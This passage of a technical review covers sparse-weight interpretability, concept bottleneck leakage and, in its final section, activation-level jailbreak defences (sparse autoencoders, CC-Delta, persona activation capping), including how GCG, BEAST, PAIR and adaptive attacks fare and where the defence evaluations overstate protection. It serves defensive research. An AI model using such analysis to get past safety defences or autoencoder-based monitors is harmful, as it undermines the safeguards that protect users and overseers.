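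Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits altogether and tested single weights. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight mattered. Then they put the weight back only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and putting the weight back everywhere else undid no more than 25%. (A rule that applied to more than half of all tokens didn't count.)

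On ten fresh samples of text, 15.0% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. This is good evidence that sparse weights are easier to read, because the test measures what each weight does in an otherwise complete model, on text not used to write the rule. However, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model had no reliable short description.

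Removing weights after training doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image-classifying transformers and then retrained them. The connections formed more distinct groups, but the circuits for individual classes contained slightly more units than before. Zhang prevented LayerNorm from magnifying the remaining units, because otherwise the pruned networks' circuits would have looked smaller.

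### Ordinary neurons as a baseline

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the belief behind all these methods, that an ordinary model's neurons are poor units for explaining its behaviour. It studies Llama 3.1 8B, a language model trained without readability constraints. On subject-verb agreement, as in "the parents are", about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

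Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they used the output of the MLP layer, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before that matrix gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or reversing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

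A commenter on Drori's post suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons might have the same flaw as the sparse circuits, which is that anyone who removes enough units can choose ones whose effects conveniently cancel out. Arora and colleagues left less room for this because they ranked neurons by estimated influence rather than searching for the set that scored best after removal. They also changed the Dallas neurons in the full model.

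Neurons in a small circuit may still be polysemantic. A neuron that helps with verbs, for example, may do something unrelated in other sentences. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They recommend comparing any new kind of sparse dictionary with the model's own neurons.

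## Concept bottlenecks and control by intervention

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray, and then predicts the label from those predictions alone. This fixes the meaning of each concept value in advance, whereas anyone studying an ordinary network has to work out afterwards what its neurons mean. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this old idea for modern networks. If each value in the concept layer represents the concept it is named after, a person can read the model's reasons. If a value is wrong, the person can intervene by setting it by hand to correct the output.

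### Concepts first, then the label

One part of the network, g, turns an image x into k concept values. Another part, f, turns those values into a label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The structure guarantees that, on every input, the image can affect the label only through these k numbers. Both attractions also require each number to carry only its own concept.

Koh and colleagues graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and identified 200 species of bird, using 112. They trained f in several ways:

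| Training | What f learns from | X-ray error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished g | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predictions of g, while g is still training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, so λ sets how strictly the concept values must match their names.

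To simulate an expert's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting just two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An intervention changes only the model's record of the knee, so it can help even if the concept doesn't cause the disease. But correcting concepts made a joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse.

### A second message in the decimals

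Suppose a network has to tell gulls from terns using only one concept, "has wings". It predicts 0.91 for every gull and 0.97 for every tern. Both values count as "yes", so the concept prediction is always correct. But if the label predictor f outputs "gull" below 0.94 and "tern" above it, the label is always correct too, even though the true concept is identical for both species.

This is leakage, meaning that a concept's activation carries information beyond the concept itself. Now a user sees that each bird has wings and sets the value to 1. This erases the decimals that f relied on to distinguish the two species, so f labels every bird a tern. If the species are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the value the user set was correct.

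Many models pass f each concept's log-odds instead of its probability, and a "yes" with probability 1 has infinite log-odds. Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept corrected to "yes" to the 95th percentile of its training values, and one corrected to "no" to the 5th. In the example, the 95th percentile is the tern's value, so the result is the same.

### "There was never a bottleneck"

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the method is prone to this failure. They start from the training requirement that the value z_j should predict concept c_j. This means the mutual information I(Z_j; C_j), the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, should be as large as possible.

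Their next premise, that training never prevents z_j from carrying extra information, is nearly true. For a bird with wings, the concept loss is lower at 0.97 than at 0.91, but a network can draw the same distinction with 0.9991 and 0.9997, where the loss is below 0.001 for both and the log-odds still differ by more than 1. In the worst case, z_j could encode the whole image. A real network is unlikely to go that far, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

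Extra information can enter z_j because the label loss rewards anything that helps predict the label, and a list of concepts seldom determines the label completely. If z_j carries both c_j and something else, setting z_j by hand changes both. No single value of z_j corresponds to "yes" either, so Koh and colleagues had to use percentiles.

Almudévar and colleagues checked this by leaving some known factors off the concept list and testing whether another network could recover them from the concept layer. Their score is the information the layer holds about a missing factor beyond what the true concepts reveal, divided by the total uncertainty about that factor. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects in coloured rooms, a standard concept bottleneck scored 18.1% for missing factors that were relevant to the label and 20.6% for orientation, which was not, so a concept layer can leak information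 even when it doesn't help predict the label.

### Adding the missing rule as a penalty

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a term to the training loss that pushes down

I(Z_j; X | C_j)

This is the information z_j carries about the image X once we already know the concept, and it is zero exactly when z_j carries nothing else. Nobody can compute it directly for a large network. Instead, the researchers add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each concept value and pull its mean μ_j towards a fixed target t_j, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. For one concept in one image, the penalty is

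½ (μ_j − t_j)²

In the example, 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to log-odds of 2.3 and 3.5. The penalty pulls both towards 3. Even before the penalty moves them, the noise makes them harder to tell apart, so the best possible f would be right about 72% of the time instead of always.

These are the results for the standard model and for the strongest penalty. MPI3D, like Shapes3D, contains pictures of simple objects, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

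| Test set | Leakage, standard | Leakage, penalty | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy didn't fall by more than half a point on any of these sets. Almudévar and colleagues see the loss of label accuracy as showing that predictions rely less on hidden information, not as a defect. This is convincing for the first two sets, where the concepts carry little information about the label and models that pass f only yes-or-no concepts score about the same, 24.2% and 29.7%. But on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered label accuracy by three points and removed hardly any leakage. The researchers concede that complete removal is still difficult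 on varied images.

With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but label accuracy stayed at 100%, about 70 points more than the concepts can support. The leakage score covered the colours of the floor and wall and evidently missed whatever was revealing the object's shape. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy any predictor could achieve from the true concepts. By that definition, the weakly penalised model was still leaking about as much as it could.

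The penalty made interventions more reliable. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the standard model's error, while models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most, especially when some concepts were left uncorrected. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, the methods performed almost identically, as we'd expect if leakage makes interventions unreliable.

### Is a penalty a guarantee?

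A penalty in training guarantees nothing on its own, because training trades it off against the label loss and can stop with some leakage left. Similarly, a penalty on a weight matrix doesn't ensure that the matrix ends up within its limit.

The penalty's value in the finished network is more useful. By a standard inequality, with the noise and targets above,

I(Z; X | C) ≤ average over images of Σ_j ½ (μ_j − t_j)²

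where Z is the whole concept layer and C is the full list of true concepts. An engineer could measure the right-hand side on fresh images and get a ceiling on the leakage. For the gulls and terns it comes to 0.17, while telling two equally common species apart without error takes log 2, or 0.69. But the ceiling applies only to the average over images like those tested, so an unusual or hostile image could leak far more. It also depends on keeping the noise switched on when the model is in use. Without noise, f could read arbitrarily fine decimals.

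Rules in the architecture can give firmer guarantees. A hard concept bottleneck passes f only a 0 or a 1 for each concept, so f receives identical inputs for the gull and the tern. If f was also trained on true concepts, it could not have learned a code from g's mistakes. But hard bottlenecks reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, a 2026 paper that uses a similar penalty, finds that hard models start out far less accurate and improve slowly when a user corrects only a few concepts.

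Kalampalikis and colleagues fix in advance which concepts may influence which labels and remove every other connection. In their clothing example, the label "T-shirt" depends on the single concept "tops". This constraint holds on every input, but it limits only which labels leaked information can reach. The value for "tops" may still encode more than whether the item is a top.

### Do leakage scores predict failed interventions?

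Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much each predicted concept reveals about the label y with how much the true concept reveals:

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y)

H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label, so the score runs from 0 to 1. "Has wings" scores 1 because the true concept gives no information about the species, while the predicted value is enough to identify it. A companion score, ICL, measures how much more information the predicted concepts give about one another than the true concepts do.

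Leakage scores can detect differences that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label almost perfectly. After the researchers corrected all the concepts, the first model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the second did 67 points worse. The second model's leakage scores were also clearly higher.

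CTL correlated significantly with this shortfall on all eight datasets, with coefficients ranging from 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, to 0.84. Squaring these coefficients implies that CTL accounts for about 24% to 71% of the variation in how badly interventions fail. The score is therefore useful as a warning but a poor basis for approving a particular model for use.

Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the concept list was incomplete, and in 7 of 9 when f was too simple for the task. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Failed interventions show that a model leaks, but Parisini and colleagues also warn that successful ones don't rule leakage out.

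CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss leakage that appears only when concepts are combined. Suppose the decimals of two concepts each hold a random bit, and the species depends on whether the bits match. Neither concept alone reveals anything about the species, so both scores can be zero even though the pair reveals it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* by measuring I(y; ĉ | c) for all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts, then compare the losses. If adding the predicted concepts lowers the loss, they must contain information about the label that the true concepts don't.

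On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, their estimate rose and fell roughly as it should. But it depended heavily on the type of classifier, and some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. They didn't test whether the estimate predicts failed interventions. If the classifier is too weak to read the hidden signal, the estimate will show no leakage, much as a weak attack makes a network look robust.

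Some newer papers use simpler controls. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests models by giving each image shuffled concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance, and separately the true concepts, which should never reduce it. But the true concepts sharply lowered the accuracy of an existing model that had learned without human concept labels. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the values of the concepts present in each ImageNet photograph increased accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. A control that applied the corrections to the wrong concepts indicated that the gain depended on what the concepts meant. The corrections also made 2.67% of the previously correct answers wrong.

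### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If "scales" isn't on the list, a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles. Unless the missing information reaches the label by another route, the model will be too inaccurate to use.

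What matters on this view is where the extra information sits. Leakage is benign if the representation splits into a part that an intervention overwrites and a residual R that it leaves alone, and if two conditions hold. Sufficiency requires R to contain everything about the label that the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation requires each concept's own contribution to the label to be in the part that an intervention overwrites. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, L_int, the label loss computed after setting every concept to its true value. This trains the model to use corrections.

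The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 extra units with no assigned meaning alongside its 22 concepts, and the strict model had only the concepts:

| Measure | Strict model | Leaky model with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, no corrections | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept prediction (area under the ROC curve) | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The leaky model also benefited more from corrections overall. Without L_int, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections at all, as Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges.

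To see whether the leaky model worked differently, Espinosa Zarlenga compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two strict models trained from different random starts and 2.01 for a leaky model without L_int. This is good evidence that the named concepts matter in the leaky model. It is weaker evidence that they determine its answer, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and something outside the 22 concepts must account for the extra 26 points of accuracy.

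Even when a strict model's list of concepts is too incomplete to fully explain the bird's species, the concepts fully determine the model's answer, including its mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore seems wrong to add that such a model can't fully explain its predictions.

### Corrections that make things worse

L_int trains the model for the case in which somebody corrects every concept, but a radiologist or birdwatcher will usually correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people correct only some of the concepts in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the correction comes partly from within the same line of research.

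They first prove that sufficiency and localisation don't make corrections safe. Let the concept C and a hidden factor U each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the quantity to predict be Y = C + 10U. The model predicts C wrongly 1% of the time. Its residual stores Z, which is 0 if U equals the predicted concept and 1 if it doesn't, so f has to combine Z with the predicted concept to recover U.

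Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, but the model wrongly predicts that C is 0. Then Z = 0, f correctly recovers U = 0, and the output is 0. The right answer is 1, so the error is 1. Now a user corrects the concept to 1. Z is still 0, which f reads as U matching the concept, so it decodes U as 1. The output becomes 11, and the error grows from 1 to 10. Over all cases, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

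In this example localisation holds exactly, and the residual contains 92% of the information it should. Making concept errors rarer brings that share as close to 100% as we like, and raising the multiplier above 10 keeps the harm large. The proof is a stronger objection to the definition of benign leakage than to L_int. L_int would penalise this model heavily, because the model's loss is high once its only concept has been corrected.

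The experiments count against relying on L_int alone. Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained leaky models on each, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average loss on the test images ever rose above its starting value. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss slightly, by 0.0019, whereas without it the loss rose by 0.0198. But 91.2% of the orders were still harmful with L_int. Single-step adversarial training had a similar flaw, because the network became good only at the one case it was trained on.

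They then added another loss, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst rise in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78%. A model might be usable with rises this small, but they are averages over the whole test set, so the harm to individual images could be much larger. Since about half the orders were still harmful, L_mono is another penalty that makes harmful orders less common but does not rule them out.

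Part of the problem is that correcting a concept leaves the residual unchanged. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) train a model to learn how the concepts and the residual vary together for each image. When a user changes a concept, the model shifts the residual to match. In principle this could repair the example above, because with U fixed, Z always changes when the predicted concept does. How well this works depends on how well the model has learned those relationships.

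### What the two camps disagree about

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both acknowledge that concept lists are incomplete and that a strict bottleneck therefore reduces accuracy. In both, the value a user edits should represent its own concept and little else. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra variable for the remaining information, similar to Espinosa Zarlenga's residual.

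The dispute is over whether information outside a model's named concepts may influence the label. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts describe how the tumour looks under a microscope, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of them covers. They would conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model unless somebody can supply the missing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga would let the model use signs of spread through a separate channel, as long as correcting the tumour's grade still improved the recommendation. A doctor using that model could correct the grade but couldn't see or correct the information in the separate channel, which may have decided the treatment.

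## Constraints on a language model's activations at run time

Engineers have to build a concept bottleneck into a model before training it, but they can constrain a finished language model by altering its activations each time it runs, without changing its weights. They usually do this to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. One method passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, and another keeps their value along a single direction above a minimum. Both reduced harmful answers in experiments, but the tests so far probably overstate the protection.

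### An autoencoder in the middle of the model

A transformer passes information from layer to layer as one long list of numbers per token, called the residual stream. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, took autoencoders that other researchers had trained for interpretability and inserted one at an intermediate layer of each of six models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. If h is the residual stream at that layer, the later layers receive

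ĥ = D(E(h))

The encoder E computes the strength of each dictionary item, and the decoder D recombines the items at those strengths. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is lost. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck leaves an attacker less to exploit.

They tested it with two attacks that add a string of tokens, or suffix, to a harmful request. GCG uses gradients to decide which changes to the suffix to try, while BEAST searches without gradients. They optimised suffixes separately against the undefended and defended versions of each model, on about 218 requests. GCG had a median success rate of 55.0% on the undefended models and 19.05% on the defended ones. For BEAST, the medians were 19.35% and 9.7%. (The model-by-model results give GCG medians of 53.2% and 20.0%, a difference too small to matter.)

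The first column of numbers below is for the undefended model, and the rest are for the defended one. "Transferred" means the suffix came from an attack on the undefended model.

| Model | Undefended, GCG | Request alone | Transferred GCG | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 16.0% |
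| LLaMA 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% | 17.0% |
| LLaMA 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 8.8% |

Transferred attacks also succeeded less often when the autoencoder was sparser. On Gemma 9B, their success rate fell from 21.2% with about 310 active items per token to 0.9% with about 11. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the suffixes were made for the undefended model. A low transfer rate can also understate the risk. With the autoencoder at layer 5 of Gemma 9B, transferred suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time, but the request without a suffix, which an attacker can always send, succeeded 12.2% of the time.

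### Gradients that flow but may not help

Saiyed and colleagues argue that the improvement doesn't come from gradient masking, because the attacker has full access to the gradients. But accessible gradients can still be of little use for finding an attack, as on k-WTA's plateaus.

An autoencoder can produce gradients of this kind. With a ReLU encoder, the reconstruction changes with h at the rate

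∂ĥ/∂h = Σ dᵢwᵢᵀ, summed over the active items only

where wᵢ is the direction the encoder uses to detect item i and dᵢ is the direction the decoder adds back. The residual stream of Gemma 9B has 3,584 numbers per token. If 68 items are active, the gradient at that token can register changes in at most 68 independent directions. It gives no sign that a somewhat larger change in another direction would switch on a new item. Replacing a token often changes the activations a good deal, so this is a serious limitation.

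Some of the autoencoders also have jumps. The paper's formula uses ReLU, but its Gemma autoencoders come from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) describe the Gemma Scope autoencoders they used in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* as JumpReLU models. JumpReLU outputs zero until an item's raw value passes a threshold, then outputs the full value. With a threshold of 1, a raw value of 0.99 gives 0 and 1.01 gives 1.01, yet the gradient at 0.99 is zero. Saiyed and colleagues used autoencoders with the k-WTA rule itself for the sparsity tests on LLaMA 8B.

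These jumps are probably smaller than those in a k-WTA network, because training pushes an autoencoder to reproduce its input. If its error never exceeds e, its outputs for two almost identical inputs differ by at most about 2e. Nothing comparable limits the jumps in a k-WTA network, so any masking here is likely to be partial.

On LLaMA 8B, the loss that GCG minimizes averaged 1.08 with the autoencoder and 0.82 without it. Successive gradients were also more alike with the autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.50, which Saiyed and colleagues interpret as a stalled search. A search could stall because few successful suffixes exist or because the gradients don't lead to the many that do, and these results fit both explanations.

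Their other evidence for a bottleneck is mixed. On LLaMA 8B the gradients became concentrated in slightly fewer directions, but on Gemma 9B neither of the two main measures of concentration changed significantly. They also report that attack suffixes activate similar dictionary items, with an average overlap of 0.36 with one another, compared with 0.09 with random text. But random texts had an overlap of 0.33 with one another, so attack suffixes are hardly more alike than random texts are.

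### What the gradient-free attack shows

BEAST's success rate halved, which is the best evidence against gradient masking because an attack that uses no gradients can't be misled by them.

But BEAST was a weak attack in these experiments. On the undefended models, the harmful request alone had a median success rate of 25.6%, and adding a BEAST suffix lowered it to 19.35%. On the defended models, the medians were 13.1% for the request alone and 9.7% with BEAST. The autoencoder thus roughly halved the median success rate with or without the suffix. This suggests a real change in how the models respond to harmful requests, at least on average, although on LLaMA 8B the request alone succeeded more often with the autoencoder than without it. The results provide little evidence about how well the defense would resist a competent gradient-free search, which should at least succeed more often than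 the unaltered request.

GCG's results differ between model families. On all three Gemma models, suffixes optimised against the defended version did better than both transferred suffixes and the request alone, so gradients through the autoencoder were evidently useful there. On both LLaMA models, the optimised suffixes did worse than both. Against the defended LLaMA 8B, they succeeded 14.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% for transferred suffixes and 26.1% for the request alone. Athalye and colleagues described it as a warning sign when an attacker with more access does worse.

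An attacker with full access could have used any of these methods. Taking the most successful method for each defended model raises the median from 20.0% to 25.0%. Counting a request as successful if any method worked on it could raise the median further, but could not lower it. The defence would still look useful, but less so than in the headline result.

### The case missing from the longer test

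Saiyed and colleagues also ran GCG for 1,500 steps instead of 500, on 50 requests. They conclude that longer optimisation doesn't easily overcome the autoencoder. These are the success rates:

| Suffix optimised on | Suffix tried on | 500 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Gemma 9B | Defended version | 10% | 4% |
| Undefended LLaMA 8B | Defended version | 34% | 34% |
| Defended Gemma 9B | Undefended version | 32% | 38% |
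| Defended LLaMA 8B | Undefended version | 24% | 64% |
| Either defended model | The same defended model | not reported | not reported |

The conclusion is based on the first two rows, where the attack suffix was optimised against the model without the autoencoder. More steps fit such a suffix better to the undefended model, and there is no particular reason that should help against the defended one.

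The LLaMA result in the fourth row is a reason to doubt the headline figures. Suffixes optimised through the autoencoder became far more effective on the undefended model between 500 and 1,500 steps, so the search was still improving when the main experiment stopped it. The improvement also shows that the gradients were of some use. An unfinished search may be a bigger problem here than gradient masking, though either would make the defence look stronger than it is.

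The deciding experiment would optimise suffixes on the defended model and test them on that same model, increasing the number of steps until the success rate stopped rising. It would repeat this with different ways of obtaining gradients while keeping the defended model fixed, as Schmolli and colleagues did for spiking networks. It would also include a gradient-free attack that succeeds more often than the unaltered request on undefended models. If the success rate levelled off well below the undefended rate under every attack, the case for a real bottleneck would be strong. If it climbed towards the undefended rate, most of the apparent protection would have come from inadequate attacks.

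### How narrow is the bottleneck?

A sparse bottleneck can still carry a lot of information. There are about 2⁶³⁰ ways to choose 68 active items from a dictionary of 16,384, even ignoring their strengths, but only about 2³⁵⁹ possible 20-token suffixes from Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000. The activations at a single token could in principle distinguish every suffix of that length, so any real restriction must come from what the dictionary items represent.

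Those items can also change sharply after a small edit. Li and colleagues (whose paper first appeared as *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*) changed one token in a short text and compared the most active items before and after. Adversarially chosen changes left only about 20% to 30% of the original items among the most active. When they chose the token to make the active items resemble those of an unrelated text, the overlap between the two sets nearly doubled.

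Even a harmless edit, replacing a word with a synonym, reduced the overlap to between 66% and 73%, although it never switched any of the individual items under study on or off. Adversarial edits could switch more than 60% of the selected items on or off in most settings. The attack consistently failed only at activating the items with the lowest values, many of which probably never activate on any input.

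Li and colleagues tested whether the language model itself had changed by training simple classifiers on its activations to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the edits, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The model had evidently kept that information while the autoencoder's description of it changed. The activations may still have changed substantially in other ways, since a single yes-or-no property is a coarse test.

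If a dictionary contains many similar directions, different sets of items can add up to nearly the same activation, so the reconstruction can be stable even when the items are not. The finding is therefore a more direct problem for people who use autoencoder items to monitor a model than for the defence. Stable items aren't enough for safety either. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered decoder can change a model's behaviour while the encoder still describes any given activation the same way.

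### Protection or damage

An autoencoder could also lower attack success simply by making the model worse. On GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, wesg (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced the residual stream with an autoencoder's reconstruction and, for comparison, with a random point equally far from the original. The reconstruction disturbed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much. (Random errors may be unusually harmless, because some of each error probably falls in directions the model ignores.)

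A damaged model may answer a harmful request rather than refuse it, but too poorly for the answer to be useful. The results of Saiyed and colleagues on 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts hint at this. With the autoencoder, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. A third test, which only looked for refusal phrases, counted 96.0% of attacks as successful without the autoencoder and 96.9% with it, so the defended models refused no more often, at least in recognisable words. The fall under the first classifier could reflect less harmful answers or less competent ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

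Saiyed and colleagues describe a trade-off between defence and usefulness, but they report no test of general ability. A good control would add enough random noise to the residual stream to disturb ordinary predictions as much as the autoencoder does. Matching only the size of the error would be too lenient, given what wesg found. If the noise reduced jailbreaks equally well, the protection would not come from sparse features.

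Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, avoid the reconstruction problem. Their method, CC-Delta, finds dictionary items whose strengths change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shifts those items back. It then adds the reconstruction error e = h − D(E(h)) to the result. With decoder matrix W, offset b and a fixed shift s, the later layers receive

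W(E(h) + s) + b + e = h + Ws

Everything the autoencoder did to h cancels out, leaving only a fixed vector Ws. The engineer can calculate this vector once and remove the autoencoder. Adding a fixed vector to h doesn't change the local gradient, so it can't shatter gradients. The shift also doesn't constrain the model's activations, since any activation is still possible after it.

Across four models, CC-Delta gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than two methods that choose the shift without an autoencoder. It also reduced the success of attacks held out from its training, though stronger settings made the models worse at following instructions. The tests covered twelve fixed ways of rewriting a request, plus PAIR, in which another language model revises the prompt over up to twenty turns based on the defended model's answers. The main experiments included no attack that used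 the defended model's gradients. The results suggest that an autoencoder can help engineers choose what to change in a model, even when it doesn't limit the activations.

### A floor in one direction

Activation capping limits an activation along one direction and leaves the rest of it unchanged. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions while playing 275 characters, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The resulting direction, v, points from role-playing towards the model's usual persona as a helpful assistant.

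If v has length 1, the projection p = ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far an activation lies in that direction. Capping raises any projection below a threshold τ:

h ← h + max(0, τ − p) · v

With τ = 5, an activation with p = 3 moves to p = 5, and one with p = 7 doesn't change, so the method sets a floor despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which reuses the method, uses "cap" only for an upper limit.

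Capping gives a structural guarantee that p is at least τ at every capped layer, for every input. Raising values to a floor never increases the distance between two activations, so capping introduces no jumps and is less likely than k-WTA to make gradients misleading. But the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per token, so the floor leaves 8,191 perpendicular directions unconstrained. A behavioural guarantee would also need the premise that harmful answers require a projection below the floor.

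That premise is only partly true. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked harmful questions, its projection correlated with its rate of harmful answers at a strength of 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" lay at similar distances from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Still, activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

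The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Lu and colleagues capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the starting rates were in the range above, roughly 26% to 35% of the prompts still succeeded.

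This is a substantial effect for such a small intervention, and general damage to the model probably doesn't explain it, since benchmark scores were preserved. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by their results on this kind of test, which will have inflated the final figure somewhat. They also replayed conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation, and the capped model gave safer replies. The user's messages stayed the same in each replay, so these cases don't show how a conversation would develop if the user could respond to the capped model.

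Nobody in the study optimised an attack against a capped model, and all the jailbreaks relied on personas. Testing only with fixed prompts can badly understate risk. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), fixed jailbreaks succeeded against the standard version of the language model GPT-OSS-20B 12.2% of the time, while an attacker trained against it succeeded 94% of the time. Defences based on activations can fail in the same way. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against a defence with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Neither result shows that capping would fail as badly, but the 60% reduction applies only to prompts that were not designed to get around the cap.

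A suitable threshold also depends on the language of the conversation. Lu and colleagues set theirs at the 25th percentile of projections in their English data, close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured ordinary replies from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The average reply was above this threshold in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages. Applying the English threshold would therefore alter ordinary conversations in all 30, and the shift would tend to be largest in languages with little text online.

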